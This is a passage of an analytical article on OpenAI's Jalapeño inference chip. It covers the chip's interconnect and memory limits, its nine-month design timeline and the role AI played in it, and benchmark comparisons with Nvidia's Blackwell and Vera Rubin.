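A single Jalapeño could hold a model of more than 400 billion four-bit weights, but it would run it slowly. Reading all 216 gibibytes of its memory takes about 15 milliseconds, so if the chip had to do that for each token, one user would get at most 66 tokens a second. Dividing the model among many chips lets them read their parts at the same time, but they then have to exchange results. The kind of traffic between them depends on how the engineers divide the model.

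Under tensor parallelism, every chip holds a piece of each large table of weights. All the chips work on the same token and must combine their partial results before the next step, typically twice per layer. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because the messages are frequent and a late one delays every chip.

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small part of the layer selects a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. The system sends each token's numbers to the chips that hold its selected experts and collects the results. This traffic needs less bandwidth overall, but it comes in bursts because many tokens may need the same expert at one moment and few at the next.

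Each Jalapeño chip has separate links to its rack and to the wider pod. It can send 600 gigabytes a second to the other 127 chips in its rack, mainly for tensor parallelism, and 200 gigabytes a second to the wider pod of 2,048 chips, mainly for expert parallelism. Both networks use Ethernet and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches.

Six switches handle the traffic within a rack. Each can carry 102.4 terabits a second, for a total of 614.4, which equals the output of 128 chips sending at their full 4.8 terabits a second. Every chip connects to all six switches, so a message passes through only one switch to reach any other chip in the rack. The switches can keep up when all the chips send at once, as long as too many messages don't go to the same chip. Traffic between racks leaves through two more switch trays and optical cables.

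A chip reads its own memory about 26 times as fast as it can send data to the rest of the rack, and 77 times as fast as it can send data to the pod. So it makes sense to leave the weights and the KV cache where they are and send only the results of calculations, which are much smaller.

Today's models do not need a whole pod for their weights. A model with 20 trillion weights, far larger than the ones in the tests, would occupy about 10 terabytes at four bits each, or a third of one rack's memory. Shan and colleagues see the pod as room to grow to models of 10 to 20 trillion weights or requests of 2 to 4 million tokens. They estimate that this network makes up only about 10 percent of the system's total cost, so it is a fairly cheap way to prepare for that growth.

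### Reading a trillion weights 3,900 times a second

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 0.5 terabytes in four-bit form. Spread across a rack, that is 3.9 gigabytes per chip, which each chip can read in a quarter of a millisecond. The 128 chips together read about 1,970 terabytes a second:

1,970 TB/s ÷ 0.5 TB ≈ 3,900 full reads per second

If every token requires one full read, memory speed would limit a single user to about 3,900 tokens a second. At Hot Chips, OpenAI gave a lower maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second without speculative decoding. It apparently assumed a round one petabyte a second for the rack, about half of what the specifications imply. At that speed, reading 0.5 terabytes per token allows 2,000 tokens a second, and reading a one-terabyte model allows 1,000.

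Real speeds are far lower. In OpenAI's August tests, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, reached 694 tokens a second for one user, less than a fifth of 3,900. This comparison is rough. The runs that Shan and colleagues describe used groups of 8 and later 32 chips, which have much less bandwidth than a full rack, but Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, so generating each token uses only some of its weights.

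Communication accounts for part of the shortfall. Suppose the model has 60 layers and the chips combine their results twice in each, or 120 times per token. If each exchange took two millionths of a second, together they would add 0.24 milliseconds to the 0.25 that the chips spend reading from memory. The maximum speed would fall from 3,900 tokens a second to about 2,000, with no change in memory speed.

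The chips also have to read the KV cache as well as the weights, and the cache grows as a conversation gets longer. In their talk, OpenAI's engineers attributed further delays to long routes between memory and cores, competition for shared memory, and points where every core must wait for the others to catch up. The memory slices and the dedicated on-chip network are meant to shorten these delays, which faster memory would do little to reduce. OpenAI says its later chips will aim to use more of their available bandwidth rather than simply add more.

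Speculative decoding raises the maximum generation speed because one read of the weights can produce several tokens. OpenAI put the limit with this method at 5,000 to 10,000 tokens a second per user, but its published tests of Jalapeño did not use it.

### When does the chip wait for memory?

Dividing peak arithmetic by memory bandwidth shows how much calculation the chip must do with each byte to stay busy:

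13.4 quadrillion calculations/s ÷ 15.4 trillion bytes/s ≈ 870 calculations per byte

A byte holds two four-bit weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so each byte takes four calculations per token. With one user and no speculative decoding, the chip does 4 calculations per byte out of a possible 870, leaving more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle. The bottleneck shifts from memory to arithmetic when the chip works on about 218 tokens at once (870 divided by 4). With eight-bit weights, the same calculation gives about 110 tokens.

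Arithmetic limits prefill for a 2,000-token prompt, which is well above the 218-token threshold, while memory limits decode when fifty users each receive one token at a time. Mixture-of-experts models raise this threshold because the tokens in a batch go to different experts. If each token used one expert in 32, a batch would need about 7,000 tokens for each expert to receive 218 on average.

Because the two phases place such different demands on a chip, some operators run them on separate groups of chips. Shan and colleagues say this helps Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs considerably, and they were surprised that OpenAI decided against it. Jalapeño handles both phases and switches off the circuits that each phase leaves idle.

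OpenAI's main reason is that demand keeps changing. Users may send long documents and want short answers one hour, then ask for long programs the next. With two separate groups, the chips in one can sit idle while requests queue for the other, and idle chips still draw some power. The system also has to send each KV cache from the first group to the second, which takes longer for longer prompts.

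Shan and colleagues accept that separate groups of chips can do better when demand is large, steady and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, but the balance between reading and writing has shifted a lot as models moved from answering questions to long reasoning and then to work as agents. With separate groups, a company buying chips for several years would have to guess the next shift. With a single type of chip, it doesn't have to guess, but it gives up some efficiency at any given moment.

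### Why OpenAI needs other chips for training

Training processes huge numbers of tokens at once, so it is usually far above the break-even point and depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. It also needs more precise numbers, because each training step changes the weights very slightly and a format with only 16 values would round most of those changes away. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights and do much of the arithmetic in eight or sixteen bits. Jalapeño loses three-quarters of its peak speed going from four bits to eight, and Tom's Hardware doubts that MXFP4 is precise enough for training.

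Training also takes more memory than running a model. A common method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including a higher-precision copy of the weight and the records used to adjust it. A trillion-weight model would need 16 terabytes to train, compared with 0.5 terabytes to run with four-bit weights.

The network may be another obstacle to training. Large training runs can use many more than 2,048 chips. Shan and colleagues describe only one connection out of a pod, which goes through the host computers at 400 gigabits a second for every eight chips. That is about 6 gigabytes a second per chip, a thirtieth of the speed within the pod. It is plenty for prompts and answers, which are only text, but very little for chips that must repeatedly share adjustments to a large model.

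None of this rules out training on Jalapeño. OpenAI was considering its own chips for training in the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Jalapeño could already handle part of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the system adjusts the model's weights according to how well the attempts went. Generating the attempts is inference, so Jalapeño could do that while Nvidia's chips adjust the weights.

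## How was the chip designed so quickly, and how much did AI do?

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in June 2026 that they had taken Jalapeño "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months". They believed no advanced high-performance chip had been developed faster, and they partly credited OpenAI's models. But the nine months cover only the detailed design, which followed at least seven months of other work. AI models made the chip's arithmetic circuits smaller and later wrote much of its low-level software, but how much time they saved before tape-out is far less clear.

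### Nine months, 16 months or 21

At Hot Chips, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first RTL (register-transfer level) code, which sets out a chip's logic, according to ServeTheHome. The chip taped out in November 2025, so the team must have started on this code around February. OpenAI dates the concept for the architecture to late 2024.

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team. Even that count leaves out some of the preparation, because Ho was at OpenAI by February 2024 at the latest, according to Reuters. Lorica, who interviewed Ho in September 2026, said he had heard figures of nine, 16 and 19 months.

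| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL, around February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out | About a year |
| First hiring and design work, mid-2024 | Tape-out | About 16 months |
| Ho at OpenAI, by February 2024 | Tape-out | At least 21 months |
| First hiring and design work, mid-2024 | Planned first deployment, end of 2026 | About 30 months |

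At the top of the June announcement, OpenAI shortened the claim to "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong because OpenAI still had only engineering samples seven months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues add to the confusion by saying the August test results came "just 9 months into the program", when they mean nine months after tape-out.

OpenAI's February start date for the RTL also seems inconsistent with Reuters' report that month that the design was nearly finished. If Reuters' sources were describing an earlier design that the team then replaced, some of the work behind Jalapeño is older than OpenAI's timeline suggests.

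The project was fast by any of these counts. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI halved typical development times. That would make the usual time about 18 months from first RTL to tape-out, or 32 months from first hiring. The industry veterans who spoke to Reuters in 2023 expected a custom chip to take OpenAI several years.

The claim to a record is harder to judge, since chipmakers rarely publish the date of their first RTL. Google's engineers say they designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months in the mid-2010s, about half the time Jalapeño will have taken from mid-2024 to its first deployment. But that TPU was much simpler, made with an older process and without high-bandwidth memory.

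### Writing the hardware code and checking it

After engineers write the RTL, a synthesis program translates it into standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Verification engineers simulate the design to check that it behaves as intended. Layout engineers place the cells and wire them together. A problem at any of these steps can require engineers to revise the RTL.

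Chip teams usually try to settle the specification early in this process, but OpenAI's engineers kept changing it. They simulated language models running on the planned chip, checked the size and speed of the circuits, revised the RTL and tested again. They told the Hot Chips audience they had made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL.

This is the best evidence that new tools shortened the schedule. A late change means repeating tests and often redoing part of the layout, so managers normally forbid large changes well before the freeze. A team that allows large changes late must be able to check its work quickly.

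AI was only one of those tools. OpenAI's engineers used an internal model with XLS, an open-source hardware language that began at Google. In XLS, an engineer describes what a circuit should calculate, and conventional software works out how to divide the calculation among clock cycles. This makes late changes easier, whether a person or a model writes them.

Ho described the role of AI agents at an event held by Synopsys, a maker of chip design software. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, his engineers started "hundreds of them" to work on verification, area and timing closure, which means adjusting a design until every signal arrives within its clock cycle. Ho said this was "a lot less straightforward" than having an agent write software. An agent writing software can often compile and test a change in seconds, but checking a change to a chip can take hours because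 the chip must still give the right answers, meet the clock speed and stay within limits on area and power.

Research outside OpenAI shows that checking is a large part of the work of designing a chip. *CHIA* (2026) used language models to add three sets of instructions to MegaBOOM, an open-source processor core. Writing the code took little computing. Simulations comparing the new design with a reference took between 50 and 66 percent of the machine time, and generating tests took another quarter to a third. The two larger sets needed a cluster with 1,024 processor cores. A model that writes RTL quickly therefore saves little time unless the team can also run many tests at once, as OpenAI could.

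Neither OpenAI's June and August announcements nor ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide account of the Hot Chips talk supports the claim that AI wrote more than half of Jalapeño's core. The AI contributions OpenAI has described in detail are improvements to particular circuits. Even a reliable count of AI-written lines would reveal little about who designed the core, since an engineer can decide how a circuit should work and have a model write the code.

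### Smaller multipliers and adders

In November 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on these improvements, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The figures here come from a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI began using its 2024 model GPT-4o on Jalapeño's design in early 2025. OpenAI estimates that its models' changes reduced the standard-cell area of the chip's vector units by about 13 percent and of its matrix units by about 10 percent. The matrix units do the large multiplications by an AI model's weights. The vector units handle most of the other arithmetic, applying one operation to many numbers at once.

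The models rewrote the circuits that add, multiply and convert numbers. One multiplier became about 15 percent smaller and now takes one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15 percent but still takes two cycles.

Simplifying a circuit can make it both smaller and faster. A two-cycle multiplier does half the work in the first cycle, stores the intermediate result in registers and finishes in the second. If engineers can simplify the logic until all of it fits into one cycle, they no longer need those registers. Each result is also ready sooner, which helps when the next step depends on it. The chip does not necessarily do twice as many multiplications, because a two-cycle multiplier can usually start a new one every cycle.

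OpenAI gave slightly different figures in August, when it told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the vector units' area by 8 percent, not 13, and the matrix units' by 10. The November figure covers only standard cells, not large blocks of memory, so the August figure may have used a broader measure of area.

At Hot Chips, OpenAI also reported a 56 percent improvement over a human-designed multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format, on a measure that combines power, performance and area. This could be the multiplier in the November report. For a circuit with 85 percent of the area and half the delay, multiplying the two gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, an improvement of about 57 percent. Readers who saw only the 56 percent figure could easily have thought the multiplier was half the size.

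OpenAI confirmed the changes when it tested the finished silicon. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but the savings are still estimates because nobody manufactured the chip with the old circuits for comparison. The percentage saved across the whole chip is also smaller. If the affected cells filled 40 percent of the die, for example, shrinking them by 10 to 13 percent would free 4 or 5 percent of it. OpenAI used the space to fit in more computing power.

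Greg Brockman had described "massive area reductions" on OpenAI's podcast, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said the models had started from components that people had already optimized and found improvements that would have taken designers weeks. "Massive" exaggerates a reduction of 10 to 13 percent, but a tenth is a lot to gain on adders and multipliers, which engineers have been refining for decades and which a chip repeats thousands of times.

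Independent research reports gains of this kind. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes new RTL, a synthesis program measures the result, and the model continues training on those measurements. The system improved on the commercial XuanTie C910 processor's well-tuned code for a circuit that helps floating-point adders line up their results.

OpenAI has since used its models to improve the design of AMD's chips as well. The models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14 percent on measures of power, performance and area, even though AMD's engineers had already heavily optimized them. OpenAI estimated that this progress took less than five months instead of the usual time of about a year. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing.

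Although AMD is OpenAI's business partner and not neutral, its decision to replace circuits that already work is better evidence than OpenAI's estimate of the time saved, because doing so is a real risk for a chipmaker. But the AMD project is much more recent than Jalapeño's design, so OpenAI probably used far stronger models for it than GPT-4o. Saving seven months in 2026 does not mean that AI saved a similar amount of time in 2025.

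### Software written after tape-out

AI's most impressive contribution was helping to tune Jalapeño's kernels, but OpenAI tuned most of them after tape-out, too late to affect the nine-month design time. Its engineers first worked on the kernels alongside the AI, then left more of the work to a scaled-up internal version of Codex. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines of very low-level code. Automatic checks test whether the results are correct.

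For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by OpenAI's experts. The whole model did not speed up by that much, because these parts account for only some of its running time. If they took 60 percent of the time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the model about 1.4 times as fast.

Shan and colleagues saw software improvements more than double throughput at some settings in under two weeks. In eight days, OpenAI's team went from running a large model on groups of eight chips to running it on 32. Codex wrote the kernels for DeepSeek's unusual attention method without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

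Their own account suggests that the team had software to build on, although they write that it started "from zero." OpenAI programs Jalapeño in Gluon, a language it built on Triton, its existing language for programming GPUs. It also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so Codex can try out many versions of a kernel without waiting for one of the few real chips. These tools would have helped human programmers too.

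The hardware may also have been easier to design because OpenAI expected AI to write the software. AI would decide where each piece of data goes, so the chip could have a simpler memory system and on-chip network than Nvidia's or Google's chips. Simpler hardware takes less time to design and verify, although OpenAI has not said how much time this saved.

### Broadcom, experience and money

In June, OpenAI and Broadcom attributed the speed of the design to close work between hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise in implementation, and the use of OpenAI's models in "parts of the design and optimization process". Shan and colleagues see the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and very strong team. Because these other factors could also explain the speed, it is impossible to tell from the schedule alone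 what AI contributed.

Broadcom probably contributed a lot. OpenAI's hardware team had only about 40 people in February 2025, when the nine months began, and Broadcom had engineers who had taken many accelerators through layout and tape-out. Broadcom also had tested designs for the SerDes circuits, which are among the hardest parts to get right because they depend on tiny variations in voltage and timing. In Jalapeño, these circuits are on a separate small die, made with a slightly different process from the main processor. Separating them would have made it easier to reuse Broadcom's earlier work and develop the two dies in parallel.

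OpenAI's engineers also kept some of the design conventional. Several of them had worked on Google's TPU, and they gave Jalapeño the same kind of multiplier grid. The chips communicate through Broadcom's existing Ethernet switches and connect to ordinary server processors through PCIe Gen 5, an established standard. Jalapeño consists largely of repeated core slices, so much of the work on one slice applied to the others. It can also switch off faulty cores and memory channels, so a chip with a few manufacturing defects is still usable.

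The project did take some risks. Jalapeño was an early user of HBM4, and its cores manage their memory differently from those of most other accelerators. Its main die is also considerably larger than those of other inference chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects. But OpenAI had no older products to remain compatible with and no outside customers to satisfy, so it could internally settle disagreements about what the chip should do.

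AI is unlikely to explain the whole saving. As a rough calculation, if the work would normally have taken 18 months and AI halved the time needed for half of it, the project would still have taken 13.5 months. To reach nine months, AI alone would have had to halve the time for everything, including the layout that Broadcom handled, and OpenAI was working with GPT-4o in early 2025. Broadcom's components and an experienced team must have saved substantial time, and may well have saved more than AI did.

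## How does it compare with Nvidia's chips?

OpenAI published its first test results for Jalapeño on August 25, 2026. On three openly available models, the chip processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips at peak, and it completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. But Nvidia began production shipments of Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, that same month, and that will be the main competition when OpenAI deploys Jalapeño in volume. The more limited evidence comparing these two chips suggests that Jalapeño is at least roughly level with Vera Rubin per watt on short requests, but OpenAI has published no results for the long agent tasks it designed Jalapeño to handle.

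### The August tests

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of serving a request. Each prompt was about 8,000 tokens long and each answer about 1,000, much like asking for a 750-word summary of a 6,000-word article. For DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, OpenAI compared Jalapeño with GB300, the newer of Nvidia's two Blackwell products. For the much smaller GPT-OSS 120B, it used the older GB200, which is easier to beat. The table gives OpenAI's figures, with Jalapeño's first in each pair.

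| | GPT-OSS 120B (vs GB200) | DeepSeek R1 (vs GB300) | Kimi K2.5 (vs GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, tokens/s per kW | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) |
| Time to complete a request | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s (1.7×) | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s (3.4×) |
| Top speed for one user, tokens/s | 1,459 vs 535 (2.7×) | 700 vs 169 (4.1×) | 694 vs 182 (3.8×) |
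| Throughput at Nvidia's top speed, tokens/s per kW | 22,935 vs 427 (54×) | 12,258 vs 118 (104×) | 6,744 vs 120 (56×) |

Throughput here counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. Each request has about eight prompt tokens for every answer token, so Jalapeño's 19,641 tokens on DeepSeek R1 include only about 2,200 answer tokens.

The waits are shorter mostly because Jalapeño generates tokens faster. On DeepSeek R1, it took 1.43 milliseconds per token and GB300 took 5.9, so generating a 1,000-token answer accounts for nearly all of GB300's six seconds. In its summary, OpenAI also claims 2.1 to 4.1 times the performance on "highly interactive workloads". The 4.1 matches the top-speed comparison on DeepSeek R1, but the lowest such figure in the detailed results is 2.7, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

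To get throughput per kilowatt, OpenAI divided each result by the chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300. Multiplying by the ratings again gives throughput per chip, which is lower for Jalapeño than for GB300. At peak, one Jalapeño processed about 13,700 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1, compared with 16,500 for one GB300. On Kimi K2.5, it processed 12,700 to GB300's 16,600. Jalapeño led only on GPT-OSS 120B, where it beat GB200 by 11 percent. A company short of chips would therefore get more bulk work from GB300s, but OpenAI is short of electricity and would get more from Jalapeño.

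A chip's power rating also leaves out the equipment around it. With that equipment included, Jalapeño's total power is about 1.8 times its rating. If the other equipment in a GB300 system added only 40 percent to that chip's rating, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 would shrink from 1.7 times to about 1.3. Jalapeño drew less than its rated power in the tests, but OpenAI did not publish a measured figure for Nvidia's chips, so it is unclear whether comparing actual power use would widen or narrow Jalapeño's lead.

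Shan and colleagues made their own comparison using the total power a site must supply, including power for cooling. Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost all the scenarios they considered. Its advantage therefore does not depend on OpenAI's choice of measure, although the size of that advantage does.

### Why the lead ranges from 1.5 to 104 times

Serving more users at once raises total throughput but slows each user's answer, so InferenceX repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous users and different ways of dividing the model among chips. Each run gives one point on a graph, with speed per user on the horizontal axis and throughput per kilowatt on the vertical axis. The line through the best points is called the Pareto frontier. An operator on that line can gain speed only by giving up throughput, and vice versa.

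Blackwell's throughput falls much more steeply than Jalapeño's as the speed per user rises. On DeepSeek R1, GB300 processed 11,781 tokens a second per kilowatt at its peak but only 118 at its top speed of 169 tokens a second per user, a loss of 99 percent. At that same speed, Jalapeño still processed 12,258, or 62 percent of its own peak. Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt was therefore 1.7 times GB300's when both chips were at their peaks, and 104 times GB300's at 169 tokens a second per user. There is no ratio for higher speeds because GB300 could not go any faster in these tests.

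On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's lead was 1.5 times at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues report a lead of more than nine times over the next best chip at 100 tokens a second per user, and OpenAI reports 56 times at 182 tokens a second. The lead would be close to 1.5 times for a service that summarizes documents overnight, when nobody is waiting, and much larger for a coding agent that has to finish dozens of steps while a programmer waits.

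The largest multiples are the least reliable because they compare Jalapeño with GB300 at the limit of what GB300 can do, and that limit depends on the software settings. OpenAI's comparison had both systems produce one token at a time. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, another SemiAnalysis article (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), reported that GB300 could serve DeepSeek R1 at up to 300 tokens a second per user in July, with prompts and answers of the same length. With those settings, GB300 could still serve more than one user at 169 tokens a second, and Jalapeño's lead at that speed would be far smaller than 104 times.

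### What SemiAnalysis saw in the lab

In OpenAI's laboratory, Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño generate more than 700 tokens a second for a single user on DeepSeek R1, about 1,400 on GPT-OSS 120B and nearly 700 on Kimi K2.5. These speeds agree with OpenAI's published figures. The engineers also demonstrated Codex running on one of OpenAI's internal models at 1.2 milliseconds per token (about 830 tokens a second). This is one of the few public figures for an OpenAI product model on the chip, but no comparable Nvidia figure was given with it.

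SemiAnalysis's main chart compares Jalapeño with the best results for each rival chip. Those results used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which extra layers of the model itself, rather than a separate draft model, guess several tokens ahead. Jalapeño led the chart even though it generated one token at a time and didn't use separate groups of chips for prefill and decode.

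Speculative decoding is the only one of these two techniques likely to make Jalapeño faster later, because OpenAI has decided against separating the two phases. Shan and colleagues say speculative decoding typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

That factor doesn't apply equally across Jalapeño's whole lead, though. The technique should help most at high speeds per user, where Jalapeño's lead is already largest, and much less at peak throughput, where its lead is smallest. A chip serving only a few users has spare arithmetic capacity for checking guesses. When it serves hundreds at once, its multipliers are already busy, and each wrong guess takes time that could have gone to another user's token.

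Shan and colleagues expect B0, the revised version of the chip, to do about 25 percent more work per watt than the version OpenAI tested. That would raise the chip's lead at peak throughput from 1.5–1.9 times to roughly 1.9–2.4 times if Nvidia's results stayed the same, but they will change because Nvidia's engineers also keep improving their software.

### Short requests and older models

Shan and colleagues supported the results but noted that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and that they had confirmed runs in person without running the full set of InferenceX tests. Their presence makes it very unlikely that OpenAI invented the speeds, but OpenAI still chose which models and settings to show.

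A larger gap is that SemiAnalysis had seen no results from AgentX, the newer benchmark it prefers for comparing chips. AgentX replays recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The model reads files, runs a program, looks at the output and tries again, and each step adds to the text it has to process in the next. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes sessions that grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas OpenAI's tests used 8,000-token prompts.

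These sessions depend on parts of the system that a single short request barely uses. The system has to keep the KV cache from the previous step and send the next request to the chips that hold it. When thousands of sessions are open, their caches can outgrow the fast memory, so the system must move some to slower storage and bring them back in time. If it does either job badly, it has to read hundreds of thousands of tokens again or leave chips waiting. A chip that does very well on single requests can lose much of its lead here if its cache-management software is weak.

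The August tests measured the speed of each step well, but not how many long sessions a rack can run at once. This gap is awkward for OpenAI because it presented the results partly as good news for agents, and the number of sessions per rack would have a large effect on how many agents it can run on a gigawatt.

The three models were also no longer the best open ones. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for newer, larger models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as the largest model OpenAI tested. Shan and colleagues note that large, recent models are harder to get running on a new chip.

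### How much better is Vera Rubin than Blackwell?

Constantin (*OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI ran the tests itself and compared its chip with "a superseded part". Calling the GB300 superseded was slightly premature in August. Nvidia had only just begun production shipments of Vera Rubin and expected it to bring in about 20 percent of data center revenue in the quarter ending in October, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Most of what customers could get was still Blackwell. But OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño in volume in 2027, when many more of Nvidia's customers will be installing Vera Rubin.

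Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4, while Blackwell uses an older generation of memory. Rubin reads its memory 2.8 times as fast as GB300. Any competent new chip with memory that much faster should beat Blackwell at generating text. Part of Jalapeño's lead in August therefore came from newer memory, which Nvidia's customers can now get too.

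Vera Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as GB300, the newer of the two earlier chips, at 300 tokens a second per user, according to the detailed results in Ibarra and colleagues. This 5.4 is the usual figure for Rubin's advantage, but both SemiAnalysis articles state it as a lead over GB200, which cannot reach that speed. GB300 barely can, so the ratio is large for the same reason that Jalapeño's 104 is.

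Rubin's lead is smaller at more ordinary speeds. Per megawatt, it processed nearly twice as much as GB300 at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as much at around 200. These figures are for DeepSeek R1 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, and use GB300's performance in July 2026.

The Rubin data came from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia hardware. CoreWeave advertised a larger advantage for Rubin, up to ten times the tokens per megawatt of GB200. That figure compares Rubin with GB200 running its 2025 software, at about 150 tokens a second per user, where the gap was widest. Ibarra and colleagues think a comparison with early GB200 results is fair in one way, because Rubin's software is also at an early stage. For somebody deciding what to buy, they prefer a comparison with up-to-date Blackwell results.

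CoreWeave ran the test on an engineering sample, a single rack not networked to others, and SemiAnalysis did not verify the results. The July evidence for Rubin was therefore weaker than the August evidence for Jalapeño, since outside analysts at least watched Jalapeño's runs.

### Jalapeño against Vera Rubin

Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's August results with CoreWeave's July results for Rubin. Jalapeño produced more answer tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction, but they rated the two chips about equal on tokens per dollar. They consider the comparison fair because both chips were new. Nvidia finished Rubin's design in October 2025, a month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's, and neither company had had much time to tune its software.

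Jalapeño and Rubin seem closer when the hardware is busy, based on how each compares with GB300. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt was 1.7 times GB300's, and Rubin's was nearly twice GB300's at low speeds. The small difference between these figures means little, because the first uses the chips' power ratings without speculative decoding, while the second uses the site's total power with speculative decoding. Still, the figures don't suggest that either chip is far ahead for bulk work.

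The specifications also suggest that the two chips are close. A Rubin GPU contains two large processor dies, and each die can do 17.5 petaflops of four-bit arithmetic at 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño's revised version does 13.4 petaflops with one die, and the whole chip is rated at 700 watts. Jalapeño therefore roughly matches Rubin's performance per watt at Rubin's lowest-power setting and exceeds it by about a quarter at the highest.

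Ibarra and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera Rubin produces 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt when each user gets 300 tokens a second. OpenAI's peak figure for Jalapeño on the same model, converted to the same unit, is 19.6 million, or about 200 times as high. That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference between the chips, because OpenAI's figure includes prompt tokens, counts only the power used by the chips, and comes from a setting in which each user gets a much slower answer.

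Hock Tan made a more modest claim than SemiAnalysis did. On September 2, eight days after OpenAI published its results, he told investors that Jalapeño outperformed Grace Blackwell Ultra (GB300) in latency, throughput and power, and was "comparable to Vera Rubin GPUs in running OpenAI workloads", according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

Tan did not say what he was comparing. If he meant performance per watt, his statement fits the other evidence. If he meant that one Jalapeño does as much work as one Rubin GPU, the claim is much stronger. Rubin's two dies together use 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so Jalapeño would have to do at least two and a half times as much work per watt.

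Tan's claim is also hard to check because it refers to OpenAI's workloads, and OpenAI has not published results for its own leading models. He had a commercial interest in praising the chip, since Broadcom supplies it. On the same call he said that Google's newest TPU, which Broadcom also supplies, "is comparable, if not surpasses" Vera Rubin. His statement about OpenAI's chip is a reasonable summary of what the published tests suggest, but he gave no new evidence for it.

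A fair comparison requires both chips to run the same models under the same rules. As of late August, Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis test Rubin the way OpenAI had let it test Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues took this as a sign that Rubin's software was immature, but they think Rubin's hardware is as good as Jalapeño's. In July, Nvidia had committed to submitting verifiable results to InferenceX by the end of September.

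### Nvidia's response

On Nvidia's earnings call on August 26, the day after OpenAI published its results, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya mentioned Jalapeño and asked how Nvidia could justify investing in companies that were designing competing chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did not dispute the test results. He said that many custom accelerators were "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service", whereas Nvidia's platform worked in any cloud and covered everything from preparing data to training models and running agents.

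This is a good argument for a company that needs one kind of hardware for many jobs or may want to rent it out later. It has little bearing on how efficiently Jalapeño runs ChatGPT, which is what OpenAI tested.

On the same call, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Vera Rubin delivered 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300. She left out the "up to" that precedes the number in Nvidia's own article on the result. Nvidia measured it with AgentX on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the figures when Nvidia published them. If the 30 figure comes from a speed that GB300 can barely reach, as the 5.4 figure did, Rubin's typical lead is much smaller.

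Even so, Nvidia has published a result for Vera Rubin on long sessions, which OpenAI's August tests left out. The improvement over GB300 was much larger than on short requests, which suggests that Rubin's advantage grows as sessions get longer. Jalapeño's might too, since it has the same generation of memory as Rubin and a network that connects many more chips, but the August results don't show whether it does.

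Nvidia also has separate hardware for the fastest responses, where Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell was greatest. Its Groq 3 LPX, developed with the chip company Groq, was due to ship in volume to early customers within weeks of the call. Kress said it produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Huang said customers could add it to a Vera Rubin system for services that charge more for speed, but most data centers would use Vera Rubin alone because Groq 3 LPX had much lower throughput and a higher cost per token. OpenAI's tests did not include Groq 3 LPX, so they do not show whether Jalapeño can match the fastest system Nvidia sells.

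## Is the 2027 deployment on schedule?

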